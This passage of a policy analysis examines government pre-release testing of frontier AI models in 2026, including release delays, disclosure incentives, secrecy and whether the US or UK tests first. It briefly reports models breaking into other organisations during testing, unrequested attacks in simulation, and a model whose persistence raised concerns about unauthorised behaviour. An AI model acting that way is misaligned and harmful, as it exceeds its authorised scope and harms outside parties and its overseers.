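*Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined an earlier stage of review, when the FDA can refuse to consider an incomplete application. Of 103 refusals from 2008 to 2017, companies disclosed only 16, taking a median of five days to do so. The FDA later published some of the letters, usually after it had approved the drug, but 66 of the 103 were still secret in July 2019.

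Companies with shares traded in the United States disclosed 14 of 42 refusals. Private companies disclosed 1 of 35, and the company that did so was preparing to sell shares. The difference probably reflects listed companies' duty to tell investors about important events, although listed and private companies may differ in other ways.

Both studies suggest that information disclosed to a regulator does not automatically become public. If that holds for AI, the invented example probably set Δv too high. With Δv at 0.1 instead of 0.4, the added cost of disclosure falls from $20 million to $5 million. But Δv may rise if AI developers list their shares, because a listed developer may have to disclose a serious delay that a private one could keep secret. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares in 2026.

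A regulator can also change Δv by publishing its decisions. In September 2025, the FDA announced that it would release complete response letters promptly after sending them, and posted 89 older ones. Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after 3-month pause* (2026) reports that the agency suspended the practice in April 2026 after an unnamed drug company petitioned against it, then posted 14 more letters in July. On 12 November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported another apparent pause, but by 2 December the agency had posted letters it sent to Summit Therapeutics and Capricor in November.

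Companies seem to have noticed that the FDA now publishes its rejection letters. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, advised them to write their press releases assuming investors would soon see the letter. When one company, Disc, announced a rejection in February, it published the letter too. An observer quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* (2026) thought companies were giving more detail, though she had seen no formal study. If she is right, companies' honesty about a setback depends more on what officials publish than on what they privately know.

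### A regulator that can refuse

The comparison with drugs is seriously limited because CAISI, unlike the FDA, can't refuse approval. A company that receives a complete response letter from the FDA cannot sell the drug for that use until it satisfies the agency, and the letter establishes when and why the delay began. A developer that receives bad test results from CAISI can choose whether to delay release. If it delays, it can truthfully describe the delay as its own choice without mentioning the results.

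Concealment should be easier for an AI developer than for the drug companies Lurie and colleagues studied. Investors know roughly when the FDA will decide on a drug and ask questions when the date passes without an approval, but outsiders don't expect CAISI to announce a decision.

The power to refuse also changes what happens to a company that ignores advice. Chahal and colleagues found that in 27 of the 103 refusals, the FDA noted that the company had not followed advice it received before applying. In four cases, the company insisted on a full review despite the refusal, and the FDA approved none of those applications. A developer that ignored CAISI's advice could launch the next day because it would not need CAISI's approval, though it would risk its reputation, its relations with Washington, and perhaps an export order.

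Another difference is that the deadlines Carpenter and colleagues studied bound the FDA, so reviewers who ran out of time had to either approve the drug or miss their target. Under the June order, officials make no such decision when the 30 days end, so the pressure to finish on time falls mainly on the company, which has revenue at stake. The company may find that pressure harder to resist than FDA reviewers do, since the reviewers earn nothing from a drug's sales.

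## Release dates, delays and cancellations in 2026

Developers with government testing agreements repeatedly delayed or restricted models in 2026, which would be surprising if showing a model to officials made it harder to postpone. Good evidence that officials wanted the delay or restriction exists for only two of these cases. OpenAI said publicly that it limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and officials opposed wider access to Claude Mythos Preview, though Anthropic declined to comment on that. Companies gave their own reasons for most of the other delays, which came during or after a run of security incidents that might have slowed the companies down anyway.

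Fable 5 doesn't belong in this comparison, because the Commerce Department forced it off the market after its launch.

### Claude Mythos Preview

*White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic, not the government, set the first limit on Mythos Preview. On 7 April the company gave the model to about 50 organisations, with no plan for a public launch. Officials therefore had no release date to delay, but they could try to slow the company's expansion of access to more organisations.

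In late April, White House officials told Anthropic they opposed its proposal to give about 70 more companies and organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to about 120. The officials were worried about security, according to *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Some also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve that many users without interfering with the government's own use.

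The security worry had some basis, because a small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos without permission on the day Anthropic announced it. The worry about computing power has little to do with danger, since agencies already using the model had an interest in keeping other users off it, whether or not those users were safe.

An administration official who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg confirmed the opposition. Anthropic's statements show only that it chose the original limit, so the evidence for official pressure comes from the government and from unnamed people who knew about the talks.

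By June about 200 organisations had access, far more than the total that officials had opposed in April. The administration had accepted much of this growth by approving a list of 111 organisations before the dispute over the roughly 50 that Anthropic added later. If both lists were additions to the first 50, the total is about 210.

So the objection probably delayed access for some organisations by a few weeks at most. Anthropic might not have been able to serve them sooner anyway. David Sacks and other White House advisers speculated that Anthropic kept the first group small partly because it was short of computing power. It had recently signed deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom for more capacity, but that capacity would take time to come online.

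### GPT-5.6

OpenAI was much more open about GPT-5.6, a family of three models of which Sol is the most capable. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, that it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities before launch, and that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners "at their request". This is the clearest statement by any developer in 2026 that officials asked it to limit a release.

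How much control officials had over the preview is less clear. The accounts range from notification to permission:

- In its post, OpenAI mentioned only that it had told the government which partners were taking part.
- OpenAI executives said that the company sent officials a list and got feedback on it, according to a WIRED report cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*.
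- Sam Altman told employees that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information that McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, summarised.
- Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly phoned Altman and warned him not to release GPT-5.6 publicly without prior approval. This comes second-hand from Techopedia and is the weakest of the four.

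Altman's remark is probably closer to how the process worked than the public post, which OpenAI knew officials would read. But he was also explaining to his staff why the company was holding back a finished product, so he had a reason to emphasize the government's role. If Lutnick did make the call, "request" understates the pressure on OpenAI, because he had signed the letter that took Fable 5 offline earlier the same month.

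OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol before officials had finished the framework under Trump's executive order. OpenAI wrote in its post that it was still helping the administration develop the framework, which officials did not finish until August. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) described the roughly 20 partners as approved under the order. Quartz (2026) more accurately reported that the limits went beyond the order's voluntary review.

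CAISI evaluated the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions, according to Quartz. The Commerce Department approved the wider release after further testing, according to an Axios report relayed in Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*. Outsiders understood this approval as permission, as in the headline of Moon's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* (2026), although no law required permission for the release. OpenAI launched the models publicly on 9 July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated the same day, treats all three models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk.

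The public launch came 13 days after the preview, although The Indian Express had described it as delayed indefinitely. Thirteen days is a reasonable estimate of the delay if OpenAI would otherwise have released the models to everyone on 26 June. Altman called the limit "bad news" that day, which suggests he would have preferred a wider launch. The estimate excludes any time OpenAI lost in talks before the preview.

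OpenAI used those 13 days to test its safeguards. It had built filters that could pause an answer while a larger model checked it, and it wanted to learn from the preview whether they blocked legitimate work. Outside experts also continued to attack the safeguards. Some of this work might have been harder with millions of users, so the delay probably cost OpenAI less than 13 days of sales.

The company still objected in its post that government control of access kept the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer networks, and that such control should not become the long-term default. It accepted the limit as the best way to reach a broad release within weeks.

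### GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and Muse

OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of "Critical" cyber capability, the top level in the company's own rules for dangerous models, called the Preparedness Framework. On 7 August the company warned that it could not rule out that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, would reach that level, Reuters reported. It began releasing Astra 27 days later, on 3 September.

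Nobody can say how much of those 27 days was a delay without knowing when OpenAI had meant to launch. It is clearer that OpenAI did not wait for government testers to finish, since UK AISI was still testing when the system card came out. The launch cut the testing short, whereas critics of government review expect testing to delay launches.

OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but dropped the plan on 28 September. Its own researchers had raised security concerns, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this version "didn't quite meet the bar".

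There is no strong evidence that government officials contributed to the decision. OpenAI had an agreement with CAISI, but it attributed the decision to its own tests, and neither Jain's statement nor Beaumont's report mentions government testing. The news came a day before AI executives were due to meet Trump in Washington, but the Wall Street Journal broke the story, so OpenAI may not have chosen the day.

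Beaumont described the decision as a delay, while other outlets called it a cancellation. The practical difference was small, because OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, after UK AISI had tested a pre-release copy. If GPT-6.2 replaced GPT-6.1, customers got an improved Astra two and a half to seven weeks later than planned, depending on when in October the earlier model was due.

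Meta also held back a Muse model. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited safety and security concerns in September, according to ETV Bharat, an Indian news outlet. Meta had disclosed on 5 August that a Muse model hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports Meta's explanation that a "misconfiguration" by the testing firm Irregular had let the model access the internet. It is not known whether the incident caused the delay.

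Meta was not among the five developers that had agreements with CAISI in May, so officials may not have seen its model before the company delayed it.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google included government testing in its launch plan for Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September and gave to selected cybersecurity partners through a programme called Fairwind. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, Google vets the partners, restricts the model to approved teams, and forbids partners to share or resell their access.

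Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reported that Google would not say when other customers would get Argon, only that wider release would follow testing with US agencies and a small group of partners. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 13 October that the model was available to everyone.

The restricted stage lasted 13 days, the same as for GPT-5.6. But Google presented the testing as part of its own plan, and officials are not known to have asked it to hold the model back. Because Google had not announced a release date, outsiders could not tell whether the model was late.

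Executive Order 14409 proposes up to 30 days of government access before trusted partners get a model, but Google was still arranging the government's access to Argon when it announced the model to partners. Officials may have tested an earlier version, or Google may not have used the full window. If the government and the partners tested Argon at the same time, the government's tests probably added few days, if any, to the release schedule.

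### Anthropic's pauses in November

On 30 November Dario Amodei published a second essay on slowing down AI development. It described two decisions that some press reports ran together.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, which had delayed some launches. The company had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Amodei called these delays "costly" but named no models or dates in the passage, which Johnson (2026) quotes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic had updated Mythos and Fable in the preceding months, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, so the pause was either very recent or allowed exceptions.

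Anthropic had also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model, when it learns general patterns from vast amounts of data. Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the postponement did not affect the models already on sale. Johnson, by contrast, opened his report by describing the six weeks as a delay to a public release.

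The difference matters because officials can't preview a model that its developer hasn't started to train, so the six-week delay is no evidence about the effects of pre-release access. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei said Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights better and improve alignment, and that the delay was not a response to any security incident. Officials are not known to have played a part in either decision.

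### The cases compared

In the table, "not known" means that the answer is not in the developers' statements or the press reports described above. Fuller records may exist, especially of how customers reacted.

| Model | What officials saw, and their part | Planned date | Actual date | Who disclosed the delay or limit | Reason given | Visible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Some agencies had the model by late April; officials opposed adding about 70 organisations | No public release planned | About 50 organisations from 7 April; about 200 by June | Anthropic for the first limit; officials and the press for the objection | Danger of cyberattacks; officials also worried about computing power | Public friction with the White House |
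| GPT-5.6 Sol | Plans and capabilities before 26 June, then CAISI tests; officials asked for limits | Not known | About 20 partners on 26 June; public on 9 July | The press, then OpenAI | Government request over security | OpenAI criticised the process |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI tested it before release; no known request | Not known | In stages from 3 September | OpenAI | Possible "Critical" cyber capability | Not known |
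| Meta's Muse model | No known part | Not known | Not known | Meta | Safety and security | Not known |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No known part | October | None; OpenAI dropped the release on 28 September | The press, then OpenAI | Poor results in internal tests | Not known |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Testing with US agencies before wide release; no known request | None announced | Selected partners on 30 September; everyone on 13 October | Google | Testing before wide release | Not known |
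| GPT-6.2 Astra | UK AISI tested it before release; no known request | Not known | Mid-November | No known delay | None | Not known |
| Anthropic models awaiting general release | No known part | Not known | Still on hold on 30 November | Anthropic | Weak misuse classifiers | Shares rose about 7% after the essay |
| Anthropic's next model (start of pretraining) | No known part | November | January at the earliest | Anthropic | Security of weights; alignment | As above |

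### Did review make releases later?

GPT-5.6 is the only model whose public release officials clearly delayed. They may also have delayed some organisations' access to Mythos Preview. UK AISI's tests did not delay GPT-6 Astra. If Google kept to its plan, the government finished testing Argon within two weeks of the model's announcement.

The delays that companies chose themselves were longer. Anthropic put off pretraining for at least six weeks, and OpenAI's customers probably waited at least two and a half weeks longer for a better Astra than if GPT-6.1 had passed. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind, as Mathur reported. By that estimate, six weeks is 12% to 23% of America's lead over China, and the 13 days that GPT-5.6 spent in preview are 4% to 7%.

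Even those 13 days may overstate the effect of the government's request. Google held Argon back for just as long without a known request, so developers might now consider a restricted stage of about two weeks prudent for their strongest models. But Google launched three months after OpenAI, when restricted launches had become more common and the government's framework was in place, so its behaviour in October is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done in June without a request.

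The figures also cover only the time after a developer announced a model. If a company privately moved its announcement from May to June to allow time for government tests, the public record would show no delay.

### How the delays became public

There is no sign that officials leaked a release date in 2026. The Information revealed the GPT-5.6 limits by reporting what Altman had told his staff, and OpenAI confirmed them in its post. The Wall Street Journal first reported the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. Its source is unknown, but there is no sign that officials had been expecting the model. Google, Meta and Anthropic disclosed their own delays or restrictions.

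An official helped publicise the dispute over Mythos Preview by confirming it to Bloomberg. This revealed officials' objection to Anthropic's plan, not a missed release date. A developer that shares its plans with officials may have to worry more about a disagreement becoming public than about a postponement becoming public.

Developers also gave the public few specific release dates. OpenAI promised GPT-5.6 to everyone "in the coming weeks", and Google declined to give any date for Argon. A two-week delay doesn't break a promise as vague as OpenAI's, so audience costs are hard to find in this record.

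### Did anyone punish a delay?

The one measurable reaction was in Anthropic's share price, which rose roughly 7% when the market opened after Amodei's essay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Scripps News put the company's value at around $1.3 trillion, which makes the rise worth about $90 billion. Shares of the drug companies Corcept and Outlook plunged after FDA rejections, but a company that chooses to wait is in a better position than one that can't sell its product.

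A one-day rise is weak evidence that investors like delays. Anthropic had listed its shares only on 19 November, and its value had already fallen far below the $2 trillion it reached on its first day of trading, so the price was moving sharply for other reasons. The essay also contained proposals for regulation, and rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Investors may also have concluded that a six-week wait before training would barely reduce near-term sales. A better test would compare Anthropic's shares with those of other AI companies on the same day.

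OpenAI was still a private company when it held back GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.1, so there was no public share price to show how investors reacted. It complained that the preview kept useful tools from customers, but gave no figure for lost sales. Customers who switched to a competitor would not appear in any of the public accounts.

OpenAI's relations with the White House don't seem to have suffered, which is unsurprising because officials themselves wanted the delay. Altman called the process "not optimal" but said he wanted OpenAI to be a dependable partner and that the government was "overall doing a good job in a very difficult situation". He may have been more polite because he needed the government's agreement to launch.

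By November, politicians had little reason to punish a company for slowing down. According to Johnson, voters had turned against AI in that month's midterm elections. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, had already promised to make AI regulation a priority. Anthropic was also under attack from people who thought it was moving too fast, so a delay could help its reputation. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its offices on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

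That may also explain why Amodei announced the delay so prominently. He wanted to push other companies towards a wider slowdown, which a secret pause could not have done. A company with less interest in looking cautious, or one that had missed a date because of poor engineering, might not have received the same welcome.

### Other explanations

Several other things changed at the same time as government access, most importantly a series of security incidents in the summer. According to KTVU, OpenAI (21 July), Anthropic (30 July), Meta (5 August) and Google (18 September) each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations. Google announced Argon with restricted access 12 days after its disclosure. The incidents gave all four developers a reason to be careful with their next models, regardless of what officials thought. Amodei denied that an incident had prompted Anthropic's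 pretraining delay, but the incidents had raised the standard he said the company was trying to meet.

Officials clearly objected in only two cases, in April and June, both before the autumn delays. They may have had less need to object by autumn, because the companies were under pressure from their own failures and Amodei had called for a slower pace in an essay that other executives endorsed. The difference between the two periods therefore does not establish that officials had lost interest or that companies had become more responsible.

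Politics complicates the earlier cases too, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was dealing with officials under normal conditions. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon while the White House considered its request to expand access to Mythos. That April, an Anthropic researcher, Collin Burns, was about to take over the government office that evaluates frontier models when the administration abruptly chose someone else, according to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI received its request about GPT-5.6 in the same month the Commerce Department shut down Fable 5.

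There are so few cases that one more could change the conclusions. GPT-5.6 is the only public example of officials delaying a general release by request. Evidence that CAISI had warned OpenAI about GPT-6.1 Astra would add a second.

The cases are also a biased sample, since they include only delays that somebody disclosed. Amodei's remark about "some model launches" shows that Anthropic had postponed releases it did not identify, and other developers may have done the same without saying so. Companies can keep even serious events quiet for months. Google's models broke into three companies in May, but Google did not disclose this until September, after the Wall Street Journal asked. A postponed launch would be easier to hide than a break-in, because there is no victim to notice it.

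## Who learns the test results, and which government sees a model first

People outside a company can notice that a model is late only if they were expecting it. Few Americans are expecting one, because the rules for government testing are secret and the results usually stay with the developer and a few officials. UK AISI publishes more, but it depends on American companies for most of the models it tests. In September 2026 the White House asked two of those companies to let American agencies test their models first.

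### Who knows what

| Who | What they usually learn | What they can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its own results, whatever testers report to it, and the real reason for any delay | Release, repair or wait |
| CAISI and the agencies that test with it | Their own results, and sometimes the planned date | Advise the developer; tell colleagues elsewhere in government |
| The White House | What companies and testing staff tell it | Ask for limits; influence contracts and export controls |
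| Trusted partners | How the model performs on their own systems | Complain, or buy from a competitor |
| UK AISI | Its own results, if it gets the model | Advise the developer; publish |
| Congress | Answers to letters and testimony at hearings, mostly after the event | Hold hearings, issue subpoenas, pass laws |
| The public | Company safety reports, UK AISI's publications and news stories | Change supplier; vote |

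CAISI's testers probably know more about an unreleased model than anyone else in the American government, but the White House has far more power over the developer, so what it learns matters. Some of that information arrives informally. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force announced that developers must also report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Such incidents can happen during testing, as when Meta's Muse model hacked another company, so officials could learn about a model from an incident report before its developer had planned to show it to them.

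Congress has had to ask for information, with little success so far. That may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and their committees, which can issue subpoenas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found that incoming committee leaders had already promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to the industry. Some of those leaders were also lobbying against a single select panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction, so several committees might demand the same documents. A successful subpoena might still not inform the public, because members can read classified papers in private.

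British legislators got an answer faster. In September Henry de Zoete, by then UK AISI's director, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He acknowledged that the institute had not received Anthropic's latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The letter was public within weeks.

### A secret framework and a silent tester

On 3 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House had finished its testing framework by the August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. Four days later, Tucker (2026) observed in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the process could influence how companies develop advanced AI even while many of its details stayed confidential.

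In early September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right urged the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Democrats in Washington were still pressing for answers on 6 October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). There is no sign that the White House has released the text since.

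The public cannot read the terms on which officials test companies' models. This is easy to miss because the White House published its accord of 29 September, but that accord covers only companies' promises about their own controls and audits.

CAISI's results have also become harder to find since it stopped publishing its research, as the Associated Press reported in November. The public already relied heavily on companies for CAISI's opinions. For example, its researchers' praise for Fable 5's safeguards comes from Anthropic's blog. That account may be fair, but a developer has no reason to volunteer an unfavourable one, and CAISI can't easily correct a misleading account if it doesn't publish.

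### Arguments for and against secrecy

Some secrecy is sensible. If CAISI had published the flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent before OpenAI repaired them, it would have given criminals instructions for taking over users' accounts. Test questions lose their value if developers can train on them. A developer might also train a model to score just below a published threshold.

Developers also have trade secrets to protect. Officials may see how a model's safeguards work and when the company plans to launch it, which competitors would like to know. This information has also been valuable to stock traders since Anthropic listed its shares in November. An official who knows that a listed company's next model has failed a test could profit by trading before the result is public, which gives agencies a new reason to limit who sees the results.

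Companies may also be more candid in private. OpenAI might have given UK AISI less access in 2025 if it had expected every weakness to appear in a public report.

I find this last argument the least convincing, because UK AISI publishes some of its results and companies have kept giving it deep access. The one serious interruption to that access in 2026 seems to have come from the White House, and nothing indicates that publication was a factor. Still, UK AISI doesn't publish everything, and it might get less access if it did.

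Secrecy also hides mistakes. UK AISI and OpenAI gave different rates for GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks in simulation, and outsiders know about the unexplained difference only because both organisations published their figures. If an American agency made a mistake in a confidential report, only the developer could object, and it would have little reason to do so if the mistake was in its favour.

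Unequal treatment would be just as hard to detect. Officials could finish with one company's model in ten days and keep another's for thirty, and neither company would know how long the other's review took. The large developers at least know the rules, while a small company that has never read the terms can't plan a release around them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework.

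Most of the good reasons for secrecy apply to test questions, unrepaired flaws and product details, not to general rules such as who may take part, how long a review lasts and who decides when it is over. Officials could also publish how many models they had reviewed and how many days each review took, which would expose some kinds of favouritism without helping an attacker.

### America asks to go first

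On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the American government had tested them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* attributes the story to a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the part of the White House that coordinates cybersecurity policy, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

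The evidence that the request happened is fairly good. A British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In its public statement, the British government neither confirmed nor denied the request, and said that UK AISI "continues to work closely" with the American government and the companies.

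The senior American official's reasons were that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and that the developers were American companies. The official also said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". This seems to conflict with UK AISI's early access to GPT-5, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. American testers may have finished with Astra before UK AISI got access, or the policy may have been newer than the official implied.

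Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is the only model that UK AISI is known to have missed during this period. Anthropic launched it on 1 September for approved American organisations only. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* calls this the first time that UK AISI had no part in testing an Anthropic model before release. British officials had earlier suspected a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to a Financial Times report that ITPro cites. If Politico was right, the companies may not have been responsible.

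We can only infer that Anthropic was obeying the request, because the company declined to comment on Politico's story and the date of the request isn't public. But when Anthropic announced the model, it wrote that it was coordinating with the American government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad, according to enikos.gr's Greek account of Politico's story, *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. So officials appear to have had some say in when foreigners got the model.

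According to the same account, companies had to choose between withholding models from UK AISI and risking the White House's displeasure. Withholding is the easy choice, because UK AISI gets models under voluntary agreements and a company that refused it would break no British law. A company considering defying Washington might also remember the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June. By September, companies seem to have withheld models after only a request from Washington.

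### Britain gets its access back

The administration dropped the request within about three weeks of Politico's story. The Telegraph reported the change on 11 October, and Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced the next day that his government had worked with the US government and the companies to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal and said a recent meeting between AI developers and King Charles III had helped. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment to Reuters.

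The minister avoided admitting a loss of access by using the word "retain". The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that British ministers had never confirmed that UK AISI had lost access more widely.

The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which UK AISI was testing at the time, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. This is weak evidence of a change in American policy. Politico's story had named OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google. Selected partners also had Argon already, and Google opened it to everyone the day after Narayan's speech, so the British tests were "pre-release" only because the general public didn't have the model yet. GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence, because OpenAI gave UK AISI a pre-release version before launching the model in mid-November.

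It remains unclear whether British testers may now start at the same time as the Americans or must still wait. The arrangement may also be temporary. Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". A British law could require companies to show UK AISI a model before selling it in Britain, but it couldn't easily stop an American export order from forbidding them to show it.

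### Testing in sequence or in parallel

Testing by two governments takes longer in sequence than in parallel, because the developer has to wait for both tests rather than only the slower one. The September request would have added a further step, because the White House wanted time to secure American systems before the British got the model.

Suppose American tests take A days, repairs to American systems take F days, and British tests take B days. If the release waits for all three, it is delayed by A + F days or B days, whichever is longer, when the two countries test in parallel, and by A + F + B days when they test in sequence.

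The test lengths in the table are invented. The repair times come from the speech in which Narayan reported that a British government service had cut the time it takes to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. The last column assumes that the developer will not start government testing more than 45 days before release.

| American tests | Repairs | British tests | Total in parallel | Total in sequence | Days left for the British if they go second |
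|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 8 days | 30 days | 30 days | 48 days | 27 |
| 30 days | 8 days | 30 days | 38 days | 68 days | 7 |
| 30 days | 50 days | 30 days | 80 days | 110 days | None |

Repairs can delay allies' access to a model more than testing does. A test can have a fixed length, but nobody can promise when hospitals, utilities and federal agencies will finish updating their software. A rule that allies must wait until American systems are secure therefore gives them no date for access.

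A developer facing the second row would probably cut the British tests rather than accept another month's delay. The American government requests up to 30 days of access under Executive Order 14409, while no public rule reserves any time for the British. Seven days would be very little for a team that ran short of time even with GPT-6 Astra. The British would also see the model when its design was nearly final and fixing it would be most likely to delay the launch.

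Going second has some advantages. The developer's engineers have to support only one team at a time. British testers can also skip the obvious attacks and check whether the developer's fixes work, but only if the US government is willing to share its findings, and classified results may be hard to pass on. Joint testing, which the two institutes tried in 2024, would let each government check the other's work.

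The order of testing also affects who will notice a delay. The British can't tell that a model is late if they don't know it exists, but if they have a date for receiving it and the date passes, they know that the Americans or the developer are holding it back, and they have a reason to complain. One of the people who confirmed the September request was a British official, and an ally kept waiting may be more likely to leak than the agency doing the testing.

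### What publication does to a delay

UK AISI usually publishes after a developer has announced or released a model. Its figures on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks and on GPT-6.2 Astra came out two to four weeks after the models launched. Results published on this schedule can't reveal a delay, or help a developer defend one, while it is happening. When OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders had only the company's statement that the model had fallen short.

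If testers published before release, a delay would be harder to hide but easier to defend. The invented figures used earlier allow a rough comparison of the two effects. In that example, telling officials raised the chance that a delay would become public from 20% to 60%, and publication would make it certain. Publication would therefore lower a developer's expected damage only if the published explanation reduced the damage from exposure by more than 40% for a developer that had already told officials, or by more than 80% for one that had told nobody.

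A cut of 40% seems plausible when the published result shows a real danger that the company had time to fix because of the delay. Anthropic's shares rose after it explained its own delays in November, though they might have risen anyway. A cut is less likely when the result is ambiguous, or when the report makes it obvious that the delay had nothing to do with safety. Publication would help developers that delay for good reasons and embarrass those that use testing as an excuse, so the public has a reason to want it and some companies have a reason to resist it.

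Requiring agencies to publish test results would also put pressure on officials. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, it said publicly that the government had asked it to. Readers can judge whether such a request was reasonable only if they can see the test result behind it. An agency that had to publish its results might make fewer poorly supported requests, and would find it easier to justify the well-supported ones.

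Testers can also support a delay without discussing any particular product. At Prime Minister Andy Burnham's request, UK AISI published a letter on 30 November in which it had briefed him on the growing risks of AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The institute believed, with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems.

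Burnham was campaigning for an international agreement on AI, which gave him a reason to publish the letter. Ministers may be slower to release a letter that doesn't suit them. But this one came out on the same day as Dario Amodei's essay announcing Anthropic's pauses, and any developer that wanted to postpone a model that week could cite the British government's testers without revealing anything about its product.
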